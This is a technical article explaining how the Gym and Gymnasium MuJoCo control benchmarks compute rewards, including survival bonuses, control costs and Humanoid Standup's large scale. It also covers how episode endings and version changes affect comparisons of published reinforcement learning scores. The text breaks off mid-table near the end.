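# OpenAI Gym and MuJoCo control benchmarks: reward scales, environment versions and what the scores can show

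## What Gym and MuJoCo are, and how a task produces a score

OpenAI Gym, first released in 2016, is a free software library of problems for testing reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error what actions earn the most points. Some of its best-known problems involve simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The algorithm has to make them run, hop, swim or stand up by applying torque at their joints, and a separate physics engine, MuJoCo, computes how they move. Researchers call these problems continuous control because each torque can take any value within a range, unlike in a video game, where the player chooses from a short list of buttons. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, includes the same tasks.

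### How one episode adds up to a score

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the library, calls the simulated problem an environment and the learner an agent. At each step the agent sends the environment an action. The environment advances the simulation slightly and returns an observation, which is a list of numbers describing the new state, and a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses actions from observations using its policy, nearly always a small neural network that is adjusted during learning. An episode is one attempt at the task, starting from a new position, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The score a paper reports for a task is a return, usually averaged over several episodes and several training runs.

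Hopper, for example, is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. According to the *Hopper* page of the Gymnasium documentation, which the nonprofit Farama Foundation maintains, the policy receives 11 numbers (the height and lean of the torso, the joint angles, and the velocities) and outputs three torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. The reward at each step is one point for not having fallen, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. The figure counts as fallen when its torso drops below a height of 0.7 or leans more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, either way.

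Suppose an early policy moves forward at 1.5 metres per second and leans too far after 200 steps, which ends the attempt. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so the attempt takes 1.6 seconds, covers 2.4 metres and earns about 200 × 2.5 = 500 points. A better policy that hops at the same speed without falling reaches the 1,000-step limit after 8 seconds and earns about 2,500 points, five times as many, because it stays up five times as long.

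The two attempts also end for different reasons. A fall is a termination, meaning that the state of the body ends the episode. Reaching the step limit is a truncation, meaning that time ran out while the body could have gone on. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain why a learning algorithm has to tell the two apart. Most algorithms estimate the value of a state, which is the reward still to come from there, with later rewards shrunk at each step by a discount factor γ, often 0.99. After a fall there is no more reward, so the value is zero. After a truncation the algorithm should use its own estimate of the reward that would have followed. The training target for a step with reward r is therefore y = r if the episode terminated and y = r + γV(s′) otherwise, where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. The good hopper earns 2.5 points a step, so with γ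 = 0.99 the value of hopping forever is 2.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 250. Code that mistakes the time limit for a fall would train on a target of 2.5 at that point instead of 250.

A lot of code made this mistake. Before version 0.26, Gym's step function returned a single signal, "done", for both kinds of ending. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, handled the difference correctly. Version 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", partly so that old code would break visibly and its owners would have to fix it.

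### What MuJoCo computes

MuJoCo, short for multi-joint dynamics with contact, represents a body as rigid pieces connected by joints and stores the body's state as joint positions and velocities. At each time step, according to the *Simulation* chapter of Google DeepMind's MuJoCo manual, the engine first computes the acceleration at every joint from the current positions, velocities and motor torques, accounting for the forces wherever the body touches the ground or itself. It then updates the positions and velocities over a short fixed interval, which is 0.002 seconds for Hopper.

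Contact between bodies is hard to simulate. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, robotics engines traditionally tracked joints accurately but either left contact out or imitated it with springs and dampers, which work only with very small time steps. Game engines solved for the contact forces directly, but they treated each part of the body as a separate object and held the joints together numerically, which made simulations of complicated bodies inaccurate and unstable. MuJoCo combines the joint-based description with contact forces that it finds by solving an optimisation problem. It lets contacts be slightly soft, which makes the problem convex, with a single best answer. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) explain in *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* that accuracy matters particularly for learning because an optimising agent quickly finds and exploits any place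 where a simulator departs from real physics.

The environment holds each action the policy chooses fixed for several simulation time steps, then returns an observation and a reward. This interval is the control step, and its length differs from task to task. For Hopper it is 4 × 0.002 = 0.008 seconds. For Ant, the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page gives 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 seconds. Both tasks stop after 1,000 control steps, so a full episode lasts 8 simulated seconds for Hopper and 50 for Ant. The discount also applies per control step. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its value, and 100 steps are 0.8 seconds for Hopper but 5 seconds for Ant.

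MuJoCo is deterministic, so the same starting state and the same actions produce the same motion. Scores vary because the environment randomly shifts the starting position a little at each reset, and because the learning algorithm draws random initial weights for its network and tries random variations of its actions. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and two training runs that differ only in their seed can end with quite different scores.

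### From a 2012 engine to Gymnasium

Emanuel Todorov's group at the University of Washington wrote MuJoCo as an engine for model-based control, in which the controller uses a model of the physics to work out its movements (Todorov, Erez and Tassa, 2012). Roboti LLC later sold it. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) dates its early use in deep reinforcement learning to 2015, when several projects used it to teach simulated robots to move.

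Those projects had no common set of tasks. Duan, Chen and colleagues tried to supply one in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) with rllab, a collection of 31 tasks ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a three-dimensional humanoid. OpenAI released the public beta of Gym in the same month, April 2016. John Schulman co-wrote both the rllab and Gym papers, and Gym adapted a few of its MuJoCo tasks from rllab.

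Tasks with the same name in rllab and Gym can differ. The larger of rllab's two humanoids has 28 motorised joints, while Gym's has 17. Duan and colleagues limited episodes of the running tasks to 500 steps and reported the return averaged over all of training. Their Half-Cheetah scores are therefore not directly comparable with Gym Half-Cheetah scores for a trained policy over 1,000 steps.

MuJoCo was still proprietary while the Gym tasks spread, and at the launch OpenAI could only direct newcomers to free trial licences. DeepMind bought the engine in October 2021 and immediately made it free to use. In May 2022, Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool announced in *Open-sourcing MuJoCo* that the entire source code was public.

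According to the Farama Foundation (2022), OpenAI gave Gym few resources after its release, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. In early 2021 OpenAI handed control to a group of outside developers, who became the Farama Foundation. In October 2022 the foundation moved the work to its own copy of the code, called Gymnasium. Gymnasium 0.26.2 was the same as Gym 0.26.2 apart from the name, so results "on Gym" and "on Gymnasium" usually concern the same tasks if the version numbers match.

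### The design decisions in the Gym paper

In its launch post for Gym, OpenAI complained that papers were difficult to compare because subtle differences in a reward function or a set of actions could drastically change how hard a task was. Brockman and colleagues described the decisions they hoped would fix this.

Gym supplies environments, defines how a task takes actions and returns rewards, and leaves the learning program to the user. This made it easy to adopt, but researchers had to decide for themselves how long to train, how many seeds to run and which returns to average. Much of the later trouble with comparing results comes from those choices.

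Brockman and colleagues also wanted researchers to report how much experience an algorithm needs (its sample complexity), not just its final score. They argued that anyone can raise a final score by using more computation, and the comparison then measures computing budgets. Their simple measure of learning speed is the number of episodes before the average return passes a threshold. They concede that they choose the threshold for each environment "in an ad-hoc way", for example as 90 percent of what a very heavily trained agent can reach. A threshold set this way depends on how good the best agent was at the time. Gymnasium's documentation still lists thresholds of 3,800 for Hopper and 6,000 for Ant.

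Another worry was that Gym had no hidden test set. Researchers train an image recognition model on one set of pictures and score it on another, but they train and score a Gym agent on the same task. They can therefore tune an algorithm until it suits that task and little else. Brockman and colleagues asked users who uploaded results to add a write-up with their parameters and code, so that others could reproduce the result and judge whether this had happened. They kept scoreboards on the website but did not want a contest. The launch post said more strongly that a technique's generality matters for research, not its score.

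Gym versions its tasks strictly because results from before and after a change to a task are not comparable. Brockman and colleagues guaranteed that any change to an environment would raise its version number, for example from CartPole-v0 to CartPole-v1. Towers and colleagues describe the same convention for Gymnasium, but say that a change in behaviour "should" raise the number. The MuJoCo tasks have gone from v0 to v5 under this rule. But the version number covers only the task's own code. Users install and upgrade the physics engine separately, and an upgrade can change a task without changing its name, as happened with Ant and Humanoid.

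### The tasks and the algorithms

Gymnasium has eleven MuJoCo tasks, which the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page describes as among its harder environments. The third column below gives the number of values in each action. Each value is a torque at a joint, except in the two pendulum tasks, where the single value is a force on the cart.

| Task | Body | Numbers per action | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
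| InvertedPendulum | Cart with a pole | 1 | Keep the pole upright |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | Cart with a two-part pole | 1 | Keep the pole upright |
| Reacher | Two-joint arm | 2 | Bring the fingertip to a target |
| Pusher | Seven-joint arm | 7 | Push an object to a target |
| Swimmer | Three-link chain in a fluid | 2 | Swim forward fast |
| Hopper | One leg, two-dimensional | 3 | Hop forward fast without falling |
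| Walker2d | Two legs, two-dimensional | 6 | Walk forward fast without falling |
| HalfCheetah | Two legs, two-dimensional | 6 | Run forward fast |
| Ant | Four legs, three-dimensional | 8 | Run forward fast without falling |
| Humanoid | Human figure | 17 | Walk forward fast without falling |
| HumanoidStandup | The same figure, lying down | 17 | Get up |

Most of the results in the following sections come from six algorithms. DDPG, TD3 and SAC learn from stored experience and use a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward of an action. TRPO, PPO and ACKTR learn from fresh experience and limit how much each update can change the policy.

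- DDPG trains a policy with no randomness of its own to pick the actions that its critic rates highest.
- TD3 is DDPG with two critics, of which it trusts the lower estimate, and with less frequent changes to the policy.
- SAC adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions random, so the size of the rewards relative to that bonus matters.
- TRPO looks for the largest improvement that keeps the new policy within a set statistical distance of the old one.
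- PPO gets a similar restraint more simply, usually by cutting off the gain from large changes.
- ACKTR also limits the size of its updates, using a cheap approximation of how sensitive the policy is to each weight.

Two years after Gym's release, *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) called Gym's control tasks the field's "de-facto benchmark", even though it was proposing an alternative. The tasks are still in regular use in 2026, though it is hard to say exactly how widely. When it released v5, the Farama Foundation estimated that "hundreds if not thousands" of academic papers use them. Newer benchmarks also build on them. The foundation's *MA Hopper*, in which several agents share one body, and its *MO Hopper*, which splits the reward into separate objectives, are both based on the v5 version of Hopper. Installation counts are a looser guide, because the figure on the foundation's *About* page,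 more than 400 million, covers all its libraries, many of which have nothing to do with MuJoCo.

The foundation wrote in the same v5 announcement that TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex of these tasks, and that the body models date from around 2012 and are unrealistic compared with actual robots. Researchers probably still use the tasks because they run quickly on an ordinary computer, the common algorithm libraries support them, and new methods can be compared with ten years of published scores.

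## The running tasks: what the points are made of

Six of the eleven MuJoCo tasks give points for moving forward: Half-Cheetah, Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Their rewards follow one pattern. At each control step the environment measures how fast the body moved and how hard it worked, and combines the results into a single number:

reward = survival bonus + (speed weight × v) − (control weight × A) − (contact weight × F)

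Here v is the forward speed in metres per second over that control step. A is the sum of the squares of the numbers in the action, so it grows when the policy uses large torques. F, which only Ant and Humanoid have, is the sum of the squares of the contact forces on the body parts. The table gives the default weights and ending rules for version 5 of the tasks, taken from Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, *Swimmer*, *Walker2D* and *Humanoid* pages and the Farama Foundation's pages on Hopper and Ant.

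| Task | Reward per control step | The episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | v − 0.1 A | never |
| Swimmer | v − 0.0001 A | never |
| Hopper | 1 + v − 0.001 A | the torso drops to 0.7 m or leans 0.2 radians, or another position or velocity reaches ±100 |
| Walker2d | 1 + v − 0.001 A | the torso leaves the range 0.8 to 2.0 m or leans 1 radian |
| Ant | 1 + v − 0.5 A − 0.0005 F | the torso leaves the range 0.2 to 1.0 m, or the simulation produces a value that is not finite |
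| Humanoid | 5 + 1.25 v − 0.1 A − 0.0000005 F | the torso leaves the range 1.0 to 2.0 m |

Ant limits each contact force to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, and Humanoid limits the whole contact cost to 10 points a step. (In some software versions the contact forces always read zero, and the last term then disappears from both tasks.)

The rules for deciding that a robot has fallen are crude because they check only a few numbers about the torso. Walker2d can lean by up to 57 degrees before the episode ends, about five times as far as Hopper. Humanoid can lean by any amount if the centre of its torso stays at least a metre above the ground, so a deep crouch can count as standing. Half-Cheetah has no such rule, so if it flips onto its back it can go on collecting points by kicking itself along.

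For years these formulas were hard to look up. OpenAI's GitHub wiki page for an early version of the Humanoid task, *Humanoid V1*, described the joints in detail but left the reward as "To be completed". Older Gym documentation reversed Hopper's ending rule, stating that the episode ends when the torso rises above 0.7 metres. Hopper starts at 1.25 metres, so every episode would end immediately under that rule, and readers had to check the code to find the correct one.

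### Adding speed, effort and a constant

The reward combines a speed, a sum of squared torques and a constant into one number because a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a single number. The three terms have no common unit, so the total has no physical meaning. Speed is the actual goal. The control cost discourages violent movements, and because it squares each torque, one joint at full strength is penalised as much as four joints at half strength. The constant is a bonus that rewards the policy for staying up.

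The weights therefore determine how effort and staying up compare with speed. Running one joint at full strength for a step lowers Hopper's reward by as much as moving 0.001 metres per second slower. The equivalent loss of speed is 0.1 metres per second for Half-Cheetah and 0.5 for Ant. Staying up for a step adds as much reward as moving at 1 metre per second for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and at 4 metres per second for Humanoid (5 / 1.25 = 4).

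The control cost is calculated from the numbers in the action, so it measures torque only loosely. MuJoCo multiplies each number by a fixed factor for that joint, the gear, to get the torque. *Humanoid V1* lists gears of 300 for the joints that swing the thighs forwards and backwards and 25 for the elbows. The task limits each number to 0.4, so the strongest hip torque is 120 newton metres and the strongest elbow torque is 10, but the control cost is 0.016 points for each.

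People chose these weights by hand, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* tells users to do the same for their own robots. It recommends setting the control weight to 0 for a first prototype and raising it as needed. Its example puts a model of ANYmal B, a real four-legged robot, into the Ant task with a control weight of 0.001 instead of the default 0.5.

The choice of weights can decide which of two policies scores higher, and neither ranking is more correct than the other. MO-Gymnasium's *mo halfcheetah* splits Half-Cheetah's reward in two, one part for running forward and one for the control cost. Adding them with weights of 1 and 0.1 gives the ordinary reward. For Humanoid, the corresponding weights in *mo humanoid* are 1.25 and 0.1. Suppose one Half-Cheetah policy runs at 5.0 metres per second with an A of 5, and another runs at 4.8 metres per second with an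 A of 2. At the default control weight of 0.1 they earn 4.5 and 4.6 points a step, so the slower one scores higher. At a weight of 0.01 they earn 4.95 and 4.78, so the faster one scores higher.

The length of the control step also affects the score, though it does not appear in the formula. The environment adds the speed to the score at every control step, so covering a metre earns more points in a task with shorter steps. The next table shows this for a full episode of 1,000 control steps.

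| Task | Simulated time | Bonus for staying up throughout | Points per metre forward | Largest possible control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 50 s | 0 | 20 | 600 |
| Swimmer | 40 s | 0 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Hopper | 8 s | 1,000 | 125 | 3 |
| Walker2d | 8 s | 1,000 | 125 | 6 |
| Ant | 50 s | 1,000 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Humanoid | 15 s | 5,000 | 83 | 272 |

Each metre of forward movement earns about six times as many points in Hopper as in Ant. The control cost hardly matters in Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer, but an Ant that works every joint at full strength has to run at more than 3 metres per second to keep its reward from falling below zero. These differences are one reason why a raw average over several tasks means little, and why many papers rescale the scores before averaging them.

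### Where the survival bonus comes from

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains why a running task needs a bonus for staying up. The paper tested a better way to estimate which actions had helped by training a simulated biped and a four-legged robot to run in MuJoCo. The Farama Foundation names the four-legged robot as the basis of Ant.

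The rewards for the biped and the four-legged robot already had the four terms. At each step, the biped's reward was its forward speed plus a constant 0.2, minus small penalties on squared torques and squared impact forces. The four-legged robot's constant was 0.05. An episode lasted up to 2,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, but ended early if the centre of mass fell below 0.8 metres for the biped or 0.2 metres for the four-legged robot.

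Without the constant, falling over can be the best policy. Early in training the body barely moves forward but still loses points for its torques and impacts, so it might earn −0.1 points a step. Staying up for 1,000 steps then earns −100 points, while falling after 20 steps earns −2, so the algorithm would learn to fall as quickly as possible. A constant of 0.2 raises the reward to +0.1 a step, so staying up earns 100 points and falling after 20 steps earns only 2.

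Half-Cheetah and Swimmer need no bonus because nothing the policy does can end their episodes early.

Gym kept the bonus but made it twenty times as large. In units of speed, it went from 0.05 to 1 metre per second for the four-legged robot and from 0.2 to 4 for the humanoid. The documentation gives no reason for the increase. Schulman and colleagues' biped learned a fast and stable gait with the small bonus, in the equivalent of 5.8 days of practice. However, it had only 10 motorised joints to Humanoid's 17, and a body that is harder to control may need a larger bonus.

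The larger bonus does not always prevent the original problem either. An untrained Ant that picks its eight action values at random between −1 and 1 has an average control cost of 8 × 0.5 × 1/3, or about 1.33 points a step, while its bonus is only 1 point. Unless it happens to move forward, it loses about a third of a point for every step it stays up, so it would score higher by ending the episode. An algorithm that starts with smaller actions avoids this.

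### Equal scores for different behaviour

A Humanoid also receives the bonus when it stands still, although the task is meant to teach fast walking. Standing for all 1,000 steps earns 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 points, minus a control cost of at most 272 points for keeping its balance.

Other policies can also score 5,000. Before costs, a Humanoid that runs at 4 metres per second earns 10 points a step, so it reaches 5,000 if it falls after 500 steps and 30 metres. One that walks at 1 metre per second earns 6.25 points a step and reaches 5,000 if it falls after 800 steps and 12 metres. A table of results would show the same score for these two and the motionless one.

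For the four tasks with a bonus, the return depends on both how long the body stayed up and how fast it moved, and a reader who sees only the return can't separate the two. The size of the bonus decides which matters more. With the 2015 weights, a biped that stood still for a full episode would have earned 400 points, and a runner at 4 metres per second would have passed that in about one second. In Gym, the same runner needs 7.5 seconds, half of the episode, to pass the score for standing still. The Gym weights therefore reward caution more, and a policy that moves at 1 metre per second scores worse than one that stands still if it falls before step 800.

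In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained DDPG, ACKTR, TRPO and PPO on four of the running tasks, five times each with different seeds. On Hopper, DDPG learned to survive until the time limit and collect the bonus instead of running fast, and its average return was 1,632. If all the hoppers stayed up for the full 8 seconds, they moved at about 0.6 metres per second and covered 5 metres. TRPO averaged 2,965, which on the same assumption is nearly 2 metres per second.

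On Half-Cheetah the order was reversed, with 5,037 for DDPG and 1,255 for TRPO. The 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap in either task, so neither gap looks like chance. Henderson and colleagues attribute DDPG's trouble on Hopper to the random variations it adds to its actions while exploring. These can tip over an unstable body, so many of the attempts it learns from end in failure, whereas a Half-Cheetah that stumbles can carry on. Publishing only the Half-Cheetah result would make DDPG look like the best of the four algorithms, which Henderson and colleagues call unfair.

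A Half-Cheetah return is easy to convert into an average speed. A fall doesn't end the episode, so the return is always 1,000 × (average speed − average control cost). The control cost is between 0 and 0.6 points a step, so the average speed in metres per second is the return divided by 1,000, plus something between 0 and 0.6. DDPG's return of 5,037 therefore means an average of 5.0 to 5.6 metres per second, or 250 to 280 metres in 50 seconds. A cheetah that sprints and then tumbles can have the same average speed as one that runs steadily.

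The same arithmetic helps explain odd results. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO a larger policy network, its Half-Cheetah return fell to −1,180. The control cost normally accounts for at most 600 of the points below zero. So either the cheetah ran backwards at 0.6 metres per second or more, or the program sent the environment actions outside the permitted range, which would raise the control cost above 600.

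For the tasks with a bonus, a paper could remove the ambiguity by reporting the average episode length next to the return. This would take little work, because Gymnasium's environments provide each reward term separately along with the total. The thresholds in the documentation are also easier to judge when converted to speeds. Hopper's 3,800 requires about 2.8 metres per second with no fall, and Ant's 6,000 requires 5 metres per second, plus enough extra speed to offset the torque penalty.

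### Swimmers that curl up

Henderson and colleagues found that Swimmer's score could mislead, even though it should be the cleanest measure of the six. Swimmer has no bonus and no falls, and its control cost is negligible, so its return is almost exactly 1,000 times the average speed. But many small adjustments to the swimmer's movements lead to a policy that curls the body up and flails. This policy is a local optimum, meaning that any small change makes the score worse, so the algorithm stops improving even though a much better way of moving exists.

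The curled-up swimmer earns about 130 points. It drifts forward at roughly 0.13 metres per second and covers about 5 metres in 40 seconds. A graph of its return against training time rises from near zero and levels off, as it would if the policy had learned to swim. Henderson and colleagues could tell the difference only by watching video replays.

Their own averages were 214 for TRPO, 107 for PPO, 50 for ACKTR and 31 for DDPG. PPO's confidence interval was narrow, from 101 to 118, but that is not evidence that it learned the task reliably, because 107 is less than the flailing swimmer earns. TRPO clearly did best, but its 214 is also well short of Gymnasium's threshold of 360, which corresponds to about 14 metres in the 40 seconds.

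Henderson and colleagues concluded that papers should show the learned policies in action as well as their returns. That seems right, though authors choose which clips to publish, and a clip of one good run shows little about the other seeds. Knowing the scale also solves part of the problem, since a reader who knows that good swimmers score above 300 will be suspicious of 130 without any video. Video matters most for a new task, where nobody yet knows what a good score is.

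### One name, several rewards

The weights also differ between simulators for tasks with the same name. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator that runs hundreds or thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. The paper compares its Humanoid reward with the ones in MuJoCo Gym and Roboschool, OpenAI's set of similar tasks on the Bullet physics engine.

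| Term | MuJoCo Gym | Roboschool | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not having fallen | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Each metre per second forward | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Facing the target | none | none | up to 0.5 |
| Torso upright | none | none | 0.05 |
| Squared actions | −0.1 | −0.1 / number of controls | −0.5 |
| Torque | none | −4.25 | −4 / maximum torque |
| Each joint at its limit | none | −0.2 | −0.2 |
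| Foot contact | none | −1 | −1 |
| Squared contact forces | −0.0000005 | none | none |

Two of the Gym figures here differ from the published ones. Liang and colleagues give the speed weight as 0.25 because the older code divided the distance covered in a control step by the length of a simulator time step, which is a fifth as long. This made the speed five times too high, so the weight per metre per second is 1.25, as in Gymnasium's documentation. Their contact weight is ten times Gymnasium's, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

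Liang and colleagues added the extra terms because they found in experiments that these produced more natural and symmetrical running. The terms also change the reward for standing still. In their formula as written, each foot touching the ground subtracts one point, so a humanoid standing on both feet loses its whole bonus of 2. It keeps at most 0.55 points a step for facing the right way and staying upright, or 550 over an episode, compared with about 5,000 in Gym.

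They also report that about 3,000 points meant a forward speed of 2 metres per second, and 5,000 meant 4. By the Gym formula, a humanoid moving at those speeds for a full episode would earn 7,500 and 10,000 points before costs. A score of 5,000 on "Humanoid" therefore means a fast run in their simulator, but a humanoid in Gym can earn it without moving. Their humanoid also has 21 motorised joints, including ankles, while Gym's has 17 and ball-shaped feet that cannot turn.

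These differences affect a comparison in the same paper. Liang and colleagues took about 16 minutes to train a humanoid to run, using one graphics processor and one ordinary processor core. They compare this with 10 minutes on 1,440 cores for Evolution Strategies and 21 minutes on 48 cores for Augmented Random Search. For those two methods, they cite 6,000 points as the usual threshold for solving the Gym task. A Gym humanoid that stays up for the whole episode can reach 6,000 at a slow walk of about 0.8 to 1 metre per second, ignoring any contact cost. Liang's humanoid had to run at 4 metres per second. The paper warns that results from different simulators are not directly comparable, and here the mismatch probably makes its method look slower than it is.

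What a score means can also change within a single simulator. In the GitHub discussion *Inconsistency in solved return for Humanoid environment*, the user LabChameleon reported that a humanoid in Brax, Google's simulator for graphics processors and similar chips, needed about 12,100 to 12,400 points before it ran well. In an earlier comparison between Brax and MuJoCo, training had reached between 6,000 and 8,000 points on the task. A developer replied that Brax had changed considerably since then, that someone would have to repeat the analysis for each of its physics engines, and that the team had no current figure for the score at which Humanoid counts as solved.

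## Humanoid Standup: a task scored in the hundreds of thousands

Humanoid Standup uses the same simulated figure as Humanoid, but its scores are on a much larger scale. In Humanoid, a policy that makes the figure run at 4 metres per second for a whole episode earns about 10,000 points. In Humanoid Standup, a policy can earn more than three times as much while the figure lies still.

In 2017, Henderson and colleagues gave this task as an example of an "untuned" reward scale and wrote that it "can reach rewards in the scale of millions". They made the remark in passing, without a score to support it, and Humanoid Standup is not one of the four tasks on which they compared algorithms. The reward formula supports the description "untuned", but a figure that stood upright for the whole episode would earn less than half a million points.

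### A height divided by a time

The figure begins on the ground, and the policy has to get it up and keep it up. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* page for version 4 of the task, the reward at each control step is:

reward = z / Δt + 1 − 0.1 A − C

Here z is the height of the torso's centre in metres after the action, and Δt is a short time interval. A is the sum of the squared actions, as in the running tasks. C is the impact cost, which is 0.0000005 times the sum of the squared contact forces, up to a limit of 10 points.

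The figure starts on the ground, so falling doesn't end the episode and every attempt lasts 1,000 control steps. The constant adds 1,000 points to every return whatever the policy does, so it can't influence what the policy learns.

The height term is calculated like a speed. The running tasks compute forward speed as the new position minus the old one, divided by the time between them. The documentation for Humanoid Standup gives the height term as (z − 0) / Δt, with a zero in place of the old position. The result, in metres per second, is the speed the torso would need to rise from ground level to its present height within one interval. If the interval is 0.003 seconds, a figure standing motionless with its torso at 1.4 metres scores 467 on this term.

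If the formula did subtract the old height, the gains and losses of height over an episode would cancel, leaving only the difference between the final and starting heights. A figure that got up would earn about 430 points in total, however long it then stood, and one that got up and fell back down would earn nothing from height. The actual formula gives about 467 points for every step the figure stands and about 35 for every step it lies flat. Getting up early therefore raises the score, and the task needs no separate bonus for staying up, because the figure loses more than 400 points for each step it spends back on the ground.

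The formula rewards only torso height, with no term for feet on the ground, straight legs or an upright back. A figure that sits, kneels or props itself on its arms earns points in proportion to its torso height, so a policy can get a large score without ever standing.

### How long the interval is

The size of every score depends on Δt, which the documentation defines in two ways. The version 4 page defines it as the time for one simulator step, although each action lasts five steps, and says this was done "in order to inflate rewards a little for faster learning". Gym's older *Humanoid Standup* page has the same wording. The Farama Foundation's version 5 page instead defines Δt as the time between two actions, which is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 seconds. It also describes the default reward weights as "effectively the same as in v4", and its list of changes does not include a change to Δt.

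The published scores show which account is right. Since the constant adds 1,000 points and the costs are small, the average torso height over an episode is roughly Δt × (return − 1,000) / 1,000. The next table gives the return, before costs, for four average heights.

| Average torso height | Return if Δt is 0.003 s | Return if Δt is 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 m (lying, as at the start) | 36,000 | 3,100 |
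| 0.5 m | 168,000 | 11,000 |
| 1.0 m | 334,000 | 21,000 |
| 1.4 m (standing throughout) | 468,000 | 29,000 |

Holen, Knausgård and colleagues (2023), in *Loss- and Reward-Weighting for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, reached about 152,000 points with PPO. That score would require the torso to average 7.6 metres above the ground if the interval were 0.05 seconds, but about 0.46 metres with an interval of 0.003 seconds.

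More recent scores put an upper limit on the interval. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC on version 4 of the task and got returns from 26,492 to 216,170. The highest return is about 216 points a step, which a torso no higher than 1.4 metres can earn only if the interval is 0.0065 seconds or shorter. This rules out both 0.05 seconds and 0.015 seconds, the control step of the ordinary Humanoid task. The lowest return also suggests a short interval. The average torso height in that episode would have been 1.27 metres, close to standing, if the interval were 0.05 seconds, but about 0.1 metres, the height of a figure lying on the floor, if it were 0.003 seconds.

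So the divisor is a simulator step, as described on the version 4 page. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page, which documents a faster reimplementation of the Gymnasium tasks, lists 1,000-step episodes and five simulator steps per action for both Humanoid and Humanoid Standup. A full Humanoid episode lasts 15 seconds, so each control step is 0.015 seconds and each simulator step is 0.003 seconds. The simulator step is very likely the same in Humanoid Standup, but this is inferred from Humanoid and from the scores, not taken from the task's source code or model file.

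The inference matters because other humanoid models use different time steps. The one that comes with MuJoCo, in Debian's *humanoid.xml*, has a step of 0.005 seconds. Dividing by that step would give Tanaka and Mahmood's best episode an average torso height of about 1.1 metres, which would mean the figure was on its feet for most of it. But that model has 21 motors, so it is not the body in the Gym task.

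The 0.05 on the version 5 page may be left over from another task, since Ant's control step is 5 × 0.01. The page also gives the torso's starting height as 1.4 metres, where the older pages have 0.105, and says the humanoid "immediately lies down". A reader judging scores by this page would take 29,000 points to mean perfect standing, but a humanoid that never leaves the floor can earn about that much.

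### Where a million would come from

With a divisor of 0.003 seconds, 1,000 steps at 1.4 metres earn about 468,000 points before costs. A return of one million would need an average torso height of 3 metres over 1,000 steps, or about 2,140 steps at 1.4 metres. Henderson and colleagues were writing about version 1, which already had the limit of 1,000 steps, so longer episodes don't explain such a return unless somebody changed the limit.

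They may have been thinking of points added up over several episodes, since training programs often collect experience that way, or of a run in which the physics broke down and threw the body into the air. They may also have been exaggerating. The best return in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments is below 250,000.

"Untuned" is still a fair description, because the weight on the height term in Humanoid Standup is 1, whereas the older Humanoid code multiplied its own inflated speed by 0.25. Version 4 has no parameter for changing the height weight, but version 5 does. A user would have to set it to about 0.011 to make a step of standing worth 5 points, as it is in Humanoid.

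Large rewards also mean that the learning algorithm has to estimate large values. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of standing forever is about 46,800, compared with 250 for the good hopper described earlier. Targets that large can disrupt neural network training, and the task's large scores dominate an average over tasks.

### Why effort and impact hardly count

Humanoid Standup uses the same two cost weights as Humanoid, but its main reward term can reach 467 points a step, compared with a bonus of 5 in Humanoid. The costs therefore have far less influence on what the policy learns.

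Using every joint at full strength reduces the reward by 0.272 points a step, which the humanoid can offset by raising its torso 0.8 millimetres. This penalty is about 5 percent of the bonus for staying up in Humanoid, but only 0.06 percent of the reward for standing in Humanoid Standup. A policy that strains every joint for the whole episode loses 272 points out of several hundred thousand, much less than the difference between two training runs with different seeds.

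Impacts can reduce the reward by more, but only in extreme cases. A steady contact force of 400 newtons, about the weight of a 40-kilogram body, subtracts 0.08 points a step. The penalty is limited to 10 points a step, which corresponds to a single force of about 4,500 newtons and equals the reward for 3 centimetres of torso height. The formula on the version 5 page applies the limit to the squared forces before the weight, which would cap the penalty at 0.000005 points a step. It makes little difference to this task which formula is correct. Because the penalty is limited, the software versions in which contact forces always read zero can change a Humanoid Standup return by at most 10,000 points.

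Penalties this small can't discourage violent movement. A policy gains whenever such movement lifts the torso a few millimetres higher, and its return looks the same as that of a policy that gets up smoothly. To make effort matter as much as it does in Humanoid, a user would have to raise the control weight from 0.1 to about 9.

### Published scores in metres

The table below converts published returns into average torso heights, using a timestep of 0.003 seconds. Each height is a range because papers don't usually report the costs. The lower end assumes zero costs, and the upper end assumes the maximum the formula allows on every step.

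| Source | Return | Average torso height |
|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and Mahmood, lowest | 26,492 | 0.08 to 0.11 m |
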